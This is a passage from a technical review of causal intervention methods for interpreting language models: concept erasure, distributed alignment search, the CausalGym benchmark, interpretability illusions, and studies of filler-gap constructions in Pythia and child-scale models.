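FGSM changes the hidden state so that a small neural probe predicts the opposite grammatical number. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal makes a linear classifier fail. The table uses each method's most reliable setting. Increasing an intervention's strength makes it more complete at first but eventually damages the other property. Nonlinear switches were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Both kinds of switch were more reliable than erasure at every layer.

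The gap between AlterRep and INLP is striking because they use the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure aims for a hidden state that no sentence produces. "The boy" has a plural counterpart, "the boys", but English has no version of the noun without number. The validation probes were not trained on such hidden states, so their output in these cases may mean little.

The scale may also favour switching, because erasure has to bring a value very close to the probe's boundary, while a switch only has to move it past. Suppose a validation probe computes p = σ(20x), where x is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. An erasure that shrinks x from 1 to 0.1 removes 90% of the value, but p is still σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and completeness is only 0.24. A switch that only reaches x = −0.2 scores 0.98.

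In most settings, AlterRep lowered agreement accuracy from 98.6% almost to zero. Perfect erasure would only reduce accuracy to chance, about 50%, so its smaller effect on behaviour is not evidence against it. The preservation score covers only one other property, the number of a nearby noun, so an intervention could score well while damaging word meaning. The comparison did not include LEACE or mean projection, and its low scores for erasure may not apply to them. All the methods it included find their directions by predicting labels, whereas DAS trains a direction on the model's output.

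## Directions trained to change the model's output

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses many sentence pairs to train a direction, adjusting it to increase the effect of interventions along it on the model's output. These effects are far larger than those of simpler methods, but training for large effects may also produce directions that the model doesn't normally use.

### Swapping one value between two sentences

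A one-dimensional interchange intervention swaps in the source sentence's value along a single direction, as in the earlier example with "author" and "authors". With b for the base sentence's hidden state, s for the source sentence's and a for a direction of length 1, it computes

h′ = b + (a · s − a · b) a

Take hidden states with only two values, b = (1, 2) and s = (6, 2), and the direction a = (0.6, 0.8):

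- a · b = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2
- a · s = 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2
- h′ = (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4)

Copying the whole hidden state would give (6, 2). Copying only the component along a raises the first value from 1 to 2.8 and the second from 2 to 4.4, even though the second value is 2 in both sentences. An intervention along one direction can therefore produce values that neither sentence produces.

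### Seven ways to choose the direction

Arora and colleagues compared seven methods in CausalGym. All seven use the formula above and differ only in how they choose a.

| Method | Direction | Needs class labels | Uses the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trained so that the intervention makes the source's continuation more likely | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe | The weights of a classifier for the two classes | Yes | No |
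| Difference-in-means | The average of one class minus the average of the other | Yes | No |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | The same difference, with more weight on directions that vary little within a class | Yes | No |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction along which the hidden states vary most | No | No |
| k-means | The difference between the centres of two automatically found clusters | No | No |
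| Random vector | Drawn at random | No | No |

A class is, for example, all sentences with a singular subject. To train DAS, the researcher freezes the model, starts from a random direction and minimises

loss = −log p′(the source's continuation)

over the training pairs, where p′ is the probability after the intervention. If the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", the loss falls whenever a change to a makes "are" more likely. The other six methods make no use of how the model's predictions respond.

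A direction that separates two classes well can still be a poor choice for an intervention. LDA favours directions along which hidden states vary little, so swapping values along them probably moves the hidden state too little to affect the output. Probes work better with a penalty on large weights, which turns their direction towards the difference in means. In Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the probe's average log odds-ratio from 1.72 to 2.70.

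### The CausalGym benchmark

CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym. The tasks use pairs of grammatical sentences in which a small change early in the sentence requires a different continuation.

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / guards behind the managers → is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any / some |
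| Garden paths | 6 | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian → was / for |
| Subordinate clauses | 4 | While the / The lawyers lost the plans → they / full stop |
| Long-distance links | 8 | What the young man did / ate was → make / for |

Arora and colleagues tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task they generated 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs, then used each pair in both orders, which gave 400 training examples and 100 test examples. They found a separate direction for each combination of method, layer and sentence region, such as the subject or the verb, and intervened at the last token of the region.

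The score takes the best position in each layer and averages over the layers:

score = average over layers of (highest mean log odds-ratio at any position in the layer)

Suppose a model has two layers, and the effects at three positions are 6, 1 and 0 in the first layer and 1, 4 and 2 in the second. The score is the average of the largest effect in each layer, (6 + 4) / 2 = 5. The rule uses the largest effect in each layer because information from the subject has to be somewhere in every layer to reach the verb, but it can change position between layers. Choosing the best position on the test pairs themselves somewhat inflates every method's score.

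These are the averages over all tasks for Pythia-1B, with copying the whole hidden state as a reference:

| Method | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole hidden state | 4.23 | 4.29 |

A log odds-ratio of 10.74 means the intervention multiplies the odds of the source's continuation by about 46,000. The probe's log odds-ratio of 3.66 corresponds to a factor of about 39.

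PCA and k-means succeed only when the property is the main difference between the hidden states. On the test with "ever", where the sentences begin with "No" or "The", PCA scores 6.67 and the probe 7.14. On agreement across a relative clause, where the nouns vary, PCA scores 0.36 and the probe 5.23.

### The control task with "dog" and "give"

Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks from probing to check how much DAS can achieve without a linguistic mechanism. They kept the sentences and the two classes but replaced the correct continuations with two arbitrary words. In the gender task, "John walked because" should lead to "he" and "Jane walked because" to "she". In the control, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the one on the control. They calculated it at each position before choosing the best.

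In the control, DAS trains a new direction to produce "dog" and "give", but a probe or a difference in means gives the same direction as before because the classes stay the same. The control score of either method therefore shows only whether swapping the real property happens to favour one of the two words.

Correcting for the control lowers the DAS score in Pythia-1B by 69%, from 10.74 to 3.34. A single trained direction can evidently make the model switch between two words that have nothing to do with the sentence. The same correction raises the probe's score from 3.66 to 4.24, which is higher than the corrected DAS score.

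Selectivity can exceed the original score only if some control scores are negative, meaning that the intervention favoured the wrong one of the two arbitrary words. "Dog" is usually a noun and "give" is usually a verb, so the words are not neutral. The clearest case is "What the young man did was", which should be followed by a verb like "make". The control replaces "make" with "dog", though "give" would fit much better. Swapping "did" for "ate" then probably makes "give" less likely, but the control requires it to become more likely.

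| Task, Pythia-1B | DAS | Probe | Whole state | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard behind the managers **is** | 5.81 | 4.78 | 4.91 | 4.74 | 6.26 |
| No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has **ever** | 14.09 | 7.14 | 7.00 | 2.02 | 7.12 |
| While the students dressed, the comedian **was** | 21.13 | 3.33 | 4.12 | 2.85 | 3.26 |
| While the lawyers lost the plans **they** | 20.00 | 2.87 | 6.17 | 6.89 | 3.30 |
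| What the young man did was **make** | 15.56 | 5.59 | 6.04 | 4.05 | 11.38 |

The probe's selectivity of 11.38 in the last row is about twice its score on the real task, mostly because of the choice of "dog" and "give" as the control's words. Without this task and a longer version of it, the probe's average lead in selectivity falls from 0.90 to 0.52. Running the control again with the two words swapped and averaging the results would largely remove this problem.

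DAS is still more selective than the probe on 10 of the 29 tasks, including all four tasks on subordinate clauses. The reversal is therefore good evidence that most of DAS's lead comes from its training, but weaker evidence that probes find better directions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, an error that matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected it, the scores of probes and difference-in-means on those tasks rose almost to the level of copying the whole hidden state. DAS still scored higher than every other method on all 19 tasks, in each of the five model sizes they reran. The published figures therefore understate the simpler methods on many tasks, but the error does not explain DAS's lead in raw effect.

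### What the random vector rules out

Swapping values along a random vector has almost no effect, with a score of 0.03. Any sizeable effect must therefore depend on the direction chosen, not on the disturbance that every swap causes.

However, we can infer little about the model from a score this low. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole hidden state. Pythia-1B has 2,048 such directions. If copying the whole hidden state has an effect of 4.23, the average effect per direction is about 4.23 / 2,048 ≈ 0.002. A random vector would therefore score close to zero even if the model encoded grammatical number evenly across hundreds of directions.

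The random vector also does not test what DAS can achieve by searching, because DAS trains its direction for 100 steps and the random one is not optimised at all. A comparable baseline must be trained in the same way where there is nothing to find, such as on the control task or in an untrained model.

### Effects in untrained models

DAS also fails the untrained-model test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability at Scale* that a variant of DAS has substantial effects in a model with random weights. Arora and colleagues applied DAS to checkpoints from Pythia-1B's training and found an effect at every one, including the first, taken before the model had learned anything.

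A model with random weights has not learned that "any" needs a negation. But "No" and "The" still give it different hidden states, and changing a hidden state changes its output. To produce an effect, DAS only has to find a direction that differs between the two words and also affects the output. A larger effect in the trained model would show that training increased the effect DAS can produce, but not that the model normally uses the hidden state at that position.

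### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described how a trained direction can produce an effect that the model does not normally produce. In the two-value example, suppose that the later layers do not use the first value, and that the log odds of "are" rise by 2 for every unit of the second. Copying the whole hidden state changes it from (1, 2) to (6, 2), which does not affect the log odds. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) raises the second value by 2.4 and the log odds by 4.8.

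Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, because the activation along it differs between the sentences but does not affect the output. They call the second dormant, because the activation along it could affect the output but does not differ between the sentences. An intervention on a direction that combines the two uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one, which can change the output.

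They found such a case in GPT-2 Small. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They swapped hidden values between versions of the sentence with the two names in opposite orders and measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A result above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

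Makelov and colleagues first intervened on the small network in layer 8 that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this network contributes little to the task. Copying all 3,072 of its neurons had an effect of −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the right answer. A single DAS direction had an effect of 46.7%. The network compresses its 3,072 neurons into an update of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions are disconnected from the update. When they removed the disconnected part of the DAS direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. The disconnected part alone had no effect, so most of the 46.7% required both parts together.

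In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. The definition would then rule out some explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

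Makelov and colleagues' own toy network shows how the definition can depend on a choice of description. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third value carries the input to the output. But if x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping along the diagonal between the first two values changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the third value had been swapped. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates can make this supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the input, while the original third value becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

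They answer that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activity of different components. This is a reasonable defence in the GPT-2 case, where the network's layout fixes which directions are disconnected. It is weaker for a hidden state between layers, which has no comparable division into parts.

Makelov and colleagues consider the hidden states between layers, where CausalGym also intervenes, less prone to the illusion. At the same point in GPT-2, they found a direction in the hidden state after layer 8 with an effect of 140.7%, and further tests suggested that the model really uses it. Yet copying the whole hidden state, which contains that direction, had a smaller effect of 123.6%.

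### When one direction does more than the whole hidden state

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a part can do more than the whole. Suppose now that the later layers use both values, and that the log odds rise by 1 for each unit of the first and by 2 for each unit of the second:

| What the intervention copies | Change in the hidden state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | (5, 0) | 5 |
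| The value along (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 2.4) | 6.6 |
| The value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) | (3.2, −2.4) | −1.6 |

The effects of the two parts add up to the total effect, 6.6 − 1.6 = 5. The first part's effect exceeds the total only because the second part's effect is negative. The sentences differ only along (1, 0), which has an effect of exactly 5, so the first part is not a purer representation of the property.

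The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the source's continuation becomes more likely, so it favours directions like (0.6, 0.8). To test whether the loss causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last hidden state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the sentence. With the usual loss, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3. They then changed only the loss, to penalise any difference from the effect of replacing the sentence. Trained from the same starting points, the new directions had effects that differed from it by a median of 3%.

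Inside six smaller models, DAS also had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole hidden state at 16,489 of the 18,221 positions and layers tested. At 4,300 of these, copying the whole state had no significant effect in the expected direction, even when the state at another position in the same layer was copied too. The median effect of DAS at these places was only 4% of the effect of replacing the sentence.

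Part of the excess comes from attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later layers' attention weights fixed, 58% of the excess disappeared, but copying the whole hidden state still had 90% of its effect. A trained direction can make the last word attend to a position that would otherwise receive little of its attention.

Copying a hidden state at one position may understate its role, because the other positions still contain information from the base sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured what the state added when they copied a second position along with it. DAS still had the larger effect at 15,998 of the places they tested. The hidden state might also contain two real signals that cancel each other out. Even then, the rest of the model normally receives only their combined effect, so a large effect from one signal alone would still misrepresent what the model does with the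 sentence.

This also changes how to read CausalGym's results. DAS scores higher than copying the whole hidden state at every model size, by a median factor of 2.1 to 3.1. When the two are compared by selectivity instead, DAS does better on the median task only in the two smallest models.

The locations that DAS identifies are more reliable than the size of its effects. In sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", Arora and colleagues found that information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to "landed". DAS and the probe largely agreed on the most important positions in each layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map of effects by position and layer, and found that this path follows the positions and layers where copying the whole hidden state has its largest effects. But DAS also found an effect at "No" in later layers, where copying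 the whole state did almost nothing. A researcher using DAS alone might conclude that those layers still get the negation from "No".

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole hidden state tests how large the effect is, but not whether the direction is the right one. The diagonal direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network would pass this test because its effect equals that of the whole hidden state.

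### Hidden states outside their normal range

In the two-value example, the intervention changed the second value to 4.4, although it was 2 for both sentences. The model may never produce such a value from text, and its later layers may respond to it in ways that never occur otherwise. Makelov and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2, where the intervention made the small network's contribution differ strongly between the two name orders, in the opposite direction from before and beyond its usual range.

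Grant and colleagues (2026), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, distinguish harmless and harmful departures from a model's usual hidden states. Harmless departures lie in directions that do not affect behaviour, while harmful ones activate hidden pathways that cause normally dormant behaviour. An unusual hidden state is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a result. The first cases to examine are those where DAS has an effect but the whole hidden state does not.

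Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed a version of DAS that trains the intervention to reproduce the model's full next-word probabilities for the source sentence, rather than rewarding ever larger effects. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, this loss brought the effect at the last hidden state close to that of replacing the sentence, with a median ratio between 0.91 and 1.06 in each model. It worked less well inside the network, where it still produced a significant effect in the expected direction at 3,720 of the 4,630 places where copying the whole state did not. Training an intervention to match the model's normal output therefore does not guarantee that the model produces that output through its normal computation.

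### Nonlinear alignments

DAS can only find properties that lie along straight directions, but language models may represent some properties in other ways. A more general intervention first transforms the hidden states with a reversible function φ, swaps one or more of the transformed values, and then transforms the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(b) with some values from φ(s))

In DAS, φ is a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any model fits almost any hypothesis about the steps it uses to solve a task, and that such alignments can fit even language models with random weights. The paper also proves that random transformers map different inputs to different representations.

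The argument depends on two main assumptions. The first is that different inputs lead to different hidden states, so that φ can in principle identify the input and compute any variable in the researcher's hypothesis. The second is that the later layers can produce every required output from some hidden state, so that φ⁻¹ can select a state that gives the desired answer. The alignment then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. For an exact match on ordinary inputs, the model must also already give the right answers, which a random model generally does not. Fits to random models are therefore a separate, experimental result about how well a trained alignment can do on a given set of examples.

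The theorem does not apply to a single linear direction, which is far too limited to memorise arbitrary inputs. Even so, Sutter and colleagues found that linear alignments sometimes gave the intended answer more often than the model did, and suggested that these alignments may also learn the task. Rozner and Shain point out that linear DAS is flexible enough to find effects in untrained models but too rigid to find nonlinear representations, and that making it more flexible worsens the first problem.

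### Does DAS find causes or create effects?

These results may show that DAS finds real causes that other methods miss. A probe can find a difference that has no effect on the model's output, whereas DAS only keeps directions that do affect it. The best support comes from the subordinate-clause tasks. On "While the lawyers lost the plans", DAS has a selectivity of 6.89, compared with 3.90 for copying the whole hidden state and 3.30 for the probe. But "While the" and "The" differ in length, so the error in token positions probably affects this comparison.

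The other reading is that DAS creates effects that the model does not normally use. This reading explains more of the evidence, including the results in untrained models, the success with "dog" and "give", and the sharp drop in the excess when only the loss changes. However, a direction with a larger effect than the whole hidden state may still contain much of what the model uses, as the (0.6, 0.8) direction does in the last example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. A successful intervention shows that one pathway is sufficient, but incompatible explanations could pass the same test.

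For subject-verb agreement, the choice between the two readings makes little difference. On "The guard behind the managers", DAS scores 5.81, the whole hidden state 4.91 and the probe 4.78, so the probe leads to nearly the same conclusion without using the model's output. With "ever", DAS scores 14.09, while the whole hidden state and the probe score about 7. The probe's score is enough to show that the hidden states carry a signal that affects the choice of "ever". The higher DAS score is not evidence that this signal is stronger or purer.

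## Testing whether filler-gap interventions transfer between constructions

DAS can train a direction to produce almost any pair of next words, so an effect on sentences like those in its training set is weak evidence of a grammatical mechanism. Applying the direction to a different construction is a harder test. Suppose a researcher trains a direction on questions such as "I know who the man liked" and then applies it unchanged to sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Both contain a filler-gap dependency, in which the object of "liked" ("who" or "the boy") comes earlier in the sentence and its usual place after the verb is empty. If the model uses the same internal signal for both, the direction should work on the second construction too.

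The intervention should also have much less effect on otherwise similar sentences that have no gap. Without that comparison, the transfer could come from anything the two constructions share, including the words that tend to follow them.

### Seven constructions and two controls

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, ran this test on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They paired each of seven constructions with a version that has no gap. The arrow marks the expected continuation.

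| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → full stop | I wonder if the man liked → him |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like → question mark | Did the man like → him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
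| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

They trained some directions on a single construction and others on six, with the seventh held out. Each training set had 200 sentences plus their counterparts. For the smallest model, they tested on 400 sentences per construction that were not in the training data. They also varied whether the missing object was a person or a thing ("I know what the man built") and whether another clause came in between ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked").

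The first control is subject-verb agreement, as in "The boy that the man liked is" and "The boys that the man liked are". The subject noun is about as far from its verb as "who" is from the gap. If the direction simply carried information across a few words, it should affect agreement too.

The second control varies whether the verb takes an object. "Once some man ran" is followed by a full stop and "Today that boy liked" by "him". The embedded questions have the same continuations, but here they depend on the verb. A direction that simply favoured full stops over pronouns should work on this control.

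### How much of the effect transfers

At each position in the sentence, Boguraev and colleagues took the highest average log odds-ratio across layers. They divided it by the score on sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, so 1 means complete transfer. After correction for the number of tests, transfer to filler-gap sentences was significantly larger than transfer to either control at every position in the single-clause sentences and at nearly every position in the two-clause sentences.

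The regression coefficients that Boguraev and colleagues published allow a closer look at the size of the transfer. For directions trained on six constructions in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the estimate at the filler ("who") is

- 1.93 + 0.67 + 1.08 + 0.36 = 4.04 for a construction in the training set, with the same kind of object
- 1.93 − 0.67 + 1.08 − 0.36 = 1.98 for the held-out construction, with the same kind of object

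The held-out construction therefore gets 1.98 / 4.04 = 0.49 of the full effect. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Position | Held-out construction, same kind of object | Training construction, other kind of object | Held-out construction, other kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| "the" | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Noun | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Verb | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

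At the filler, changing "who" to "what" reduces the effect more than changing the construction, so the direction there seems to depend heavily on the particular filler. At the verb, the effect transfers almost completely to a new construction, but the verb comes right before the predicted word, where a direction can most easily act on that word itself. Changing the kind of object lowers the effect at the verb, while changing the construction hardly does. This may be because changing the kind of object also changes the pronoun from "him" to "it".

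Transfer also varied by construction. Embedded questions and relative clauses responded least to directions trained on the other six constructions. Directions trained only on relative clauses had little effect on other constructions, and topicalization responded weakly to directions trained on any other single construction. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop separate mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions and only 6 topicalizations. If they are right, directions from frequent constructions should transfer well, and rare constructions should respond well to them. Relative clauses and topicalization are exceptions, which Boguraev and colleagues attribute to how little these two resemble the other constructions. The account is tentative because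 there are only six frequency counts and the two exceptions were explained afterwards.

### Constructions that share their next words

Rozner and Shain objected that part of the transfer could come from overlapping continuations. Relative clauses and pseudo-clefts show the problem:

- The boy who the man liked → "was" rather than "him"
- Who the man liked → "was" rather than "it"

A direction that only made "was" more likely would transfer from one construction to the other. The agreement control could not detect this, because it compares "is" with "are", and making "was" more likely need not change their ratio.

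To measure the overlap between two constructions i and j, Rozner and Shain counted how often each word w occurs as a continuation in each:

overlap = Σ_w min(Cᵢ(w), Cⱼ(w)) / max(Tᵢ, Tⱼ)

C is the count for a word and T is the total for a construction. If one construction ends in a full stop 100 times out of 100, and another ends in a full stop 60 times and in "was" 40 times, their overlap is 60 / 100 = 0.6. For the continuations that mark a gap, the agreement control has zero overlap with either relative clauses or pseudo-clefts. Rozner and Shain call this control "anticonservative" because the lack of overlap makes transfer between filler-gap constructions look more specific than it may be.

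The transitivity control partly addresses the objection because it uses full stops and pronouns, but it does not cover "was" or the question mark, and it is only informative at the verb. Pythia processes text from left to right, and "Once some man" and "Today that boy" do not determine which verb will follow. Swapping hidden values between the two sentences before the verb can therefore transfer almost nothing about the continuation, so a low score there was almost guaranteed.

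The objection also applies to the comparisons among the seven constructions. Transfer was stronger between grammatically similar constructions, but these may also share more continuations.

### The gapless sentence as a control

A sentence with the same continuations and no gap would be a better control, and every pair in the dataset already contains one. DAS needs both members of the pair for training, but perturbation, which fine-tunes the model on a single altered example, needs only the one with the gap. Rozner and Shain could therefore use the other as a control:

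1. Fine-tune Pythia-1.4B so that "him" becomes more likely, and a full stop less likely, after "I know who the man liked".
2. Measure how far the odds move from "was" to "it" after "Who the man liked".
3. Measure the same shift after "That the man liked", which has no gap.
4. Subtract the second shift from the first.

If fine-tuning made "it" more likely everywhere, the subtraction would remove that effect. Rozner and Shain also tested on continuations that they had not used in training.

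The untrained model showed almost no transfer. Training increased the average log odds-ratio by these amounts:

| Transfer from filler-gap sentences to | Increase from untrained to trained |
|---|---|
| Other filler-gap sentences | 1.55 |
| Gapless counterparts | 0.65 |
| Agreement and transitivity controls | 0.21 |

About two fifths of the increase for filler-gap sentences also appears in sentences without a gap, so surface similarity matters. The remaining increase of 0.90 multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and is significant (p < 0.001). In the trained model, transfer to filler-gap sentences exceeded transfer to the two older controls by 1.18, so using only those controls would have overstated the effect specific to filler-gap sentences by about 30%.

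At step 512 of Pythia's training, perturbations transferred about equally to sentences with and without a gap. Transfer was especially strong between relative clauses and pseudo-clefts, which share the word "was". Transfer to sentences with and without a gap began to differ at about step 1,000, and the difference was large by the end of training. A researcher who compared the step-512 model only with an untrained one, or only with the agreement control, could have reported a shared filler-gap representation too early.

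This is good evidence that the fully trained model shares something across filler-gap constructions beyond their next words. Rozner and Shain also found substantial transfer between single-clause and two-clause sentences, where the DAS study had found little. After subtracting the gapless control, the effect was 0.69 between the two types and 1.12 to 1.36 within them. Like the DAS study, they found that topicalization transfers poorly.

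The support is limited because the gapless control removes the filler along with the gap. In five of the seven constructions the filler is a question word such as "who", so some of the transfer could come from a shared representation of question words. Topicalization has no such word, which might partly explain its low score. Rozner and Shain also did not rerun DAS with a better control, so nobody knows how much of the original effect came from shared continuations.

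### New words and new templates

A direction can also depend on the vocabulary and sentence patterns in its training set. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) trained DAS on all but one filler-gap construction in Pythia-1B and tested it on the remaining one. One test set used the same vocabulary as the training set, while the other used entirely different words and a new template. The paper also used more varied continuations so that DAS could not rely on a single word.

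The DAS directions did not generalise to the second test set. A direction can therefore pass a test on a held-out construction and still depend on familiar words or patterns. Because Kumon and Yanaka changed the vocabulary and the template together, the experiment does not show which change caused the failure.

They compared DAS with activation patching, which copies the whole output of a component from one sentence into another and requires no training. With patching, the largest effects at the last word came from the same few attention heads in all seven filler-gap constructions. Attention heads are the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Three heads stood out, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting layers from zero. The same heads also had strong effects in 20 embedded questions from real text.

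The control construction was a factual one, "Paris is the capital of" against "Rome is the capital of", with a similar distance between the related words, and it produced a different pattern. Sentences with "any" and "ever" also produced a different pattern, with the important components varying among eight constructions. This second result makes the filler-gap finding more convincing because it shows that the method does not find a shared mechanism in every group of related constructions.

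The heads are probably not specific to filler-gap dependencies. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' output by up to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs improved or stayed the same, but it also improved for binding, quantifiers and subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase. The capital-city control could not have revealed this, because it depends on a fact rather than sentence structure. Agreement across a relative clause would have been a closer comparison. Patching also shows only that the same components matter in each construction and does not test whether a hidden state from one construction works in another.

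### Sentences that block the gap

Some sentences contain a filler but do not allow the gap. "I know what she looked down and saw" is acceptable, whereas "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) trained DAS on plain embedded questions and applied the resulting directions to 33 types of sentence with joined verb phrases like these. The expected continuation was always a full stop with a gap and "the" without one, so overlapping words cannot explain differences among the 33 types.

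The directions had larger effects where the model's own predictions differed more between "what" and "that". Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the model processes these sentences with its ordinary filler-gap mechanism, which it blocks to varying degrees. But their measure of the model's predictions is mathematically the same as the log odds-ratio for replacing the whole sentence. Any direction that carried a fixed share of the difference between the two sentences would produce this correlation, whether or not it represented a gap.

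They also added a control within DAS. For every direction, they trained a second one on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped, and subtracted its effect. That effect estimates how much DAS can achieve just because the two sentences in a pair are easy to tell apart.

### Models trained on child-scale data

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether transfer also occurs in a model trained on about as much language as a child hears by the age of 12. They applied DAS to BabyLM-100M, a small GPT-2-style model trained on about 100 million words, and compared main-clause questions with topicalization. These are the average log odds-ratios after 100 million tokens:

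| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

On questions, the direction trained on topicalization achieves 74% of the effect of the direction trained on questions. On topicalization, the direction trained on questions achieves 63% of the effect of the one trained on topicalization itself. Desai and Nair had expected questions, the more frequent construction, to transfer better to topicalization than the reverse, but they found the opposite. Results from later checkpoints were inconclusive.

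When a direction was trained and tested on questions, its effect rose from about 0.8 after the model had seen 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million. Effects above 8 appeared only after about 50 million. Because children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by 18 months, Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than children do.

Desai and Nair's comparisons cover early checkpoints, repeated runs with different random seeds, and sentences with matching or different kinds of object. Transfer was 0.67 higher when the kind of object matched. They report no control construction without a filler-gap dependency. In both constructions, punctuation follows a gap, and an object appears when there is no gap, so a direction that distinguishes ending the sentence from naming an object could also transfer. They acknowledge that punctuation may be a confound.

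The early checkpoints do not rule this out, because a model also learns about punctuation during training. In Pythia, transfer based on surface similarity appeared before the model distinguished sentences with and without a gap. The child-scale study shows that something transfers between the two constructions, but it is weaker evidence that what transfers is a filler-gap representation.

### Retraining on one construction

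An earlier behavioural study, *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024), found much less generalisation. The study retrained an LSTM on the model's original Wikipedia text plus 864 extra sentences, half of them clefts such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today" and half similar sentences without a gap. If the model had a shared representation, training on clefts should also have improved its handling of other filler-gap constructions.

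They measured whether a filler makes a gap less surprising and an object more surprising. The table gives the coefficient for this combined effect, which should be negative if the model has learned the dependency.

| Construction | Before | After adding clefts |
|---|---|---|
| Clefts | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Embedded questions | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| "These snacks are tough to buy" | −1.89 | −1.88 |
| Topicalization | 0.20 | 0.80 |

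Topicalization had the most room to improve, but its result got worse. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately. However, the extra sentences barely changed the result for clefts themselves, so there was little improvement that could transfer to other constructions. Even 864 examples of topicalization had no significant effect on that construction.

Howitt and colleagues' behavioural study tested whether learning one construction helps a small LSTM learn another, while the causal interventions test whether a trained transformer uses similar signals for both. A model could learn the constructions separately and still end up with a partly shared signal. In a priming study of recurrent networks, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) found a general representation of the existence of a filler-gap dependency, but no sign of the shared grammatical constraints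 they tested.

### What makes a control construction informative

A control is informative if the alternative explanation predicts a large effect on it. A control for whether a direction merely favours certain next words must therefore use those words. The agreement control doesn't use them, and the transitivity control uses them only for some constructions. The two control sentences must also differ at or before the position of the intervention, because otherwise the swap changes nothing.

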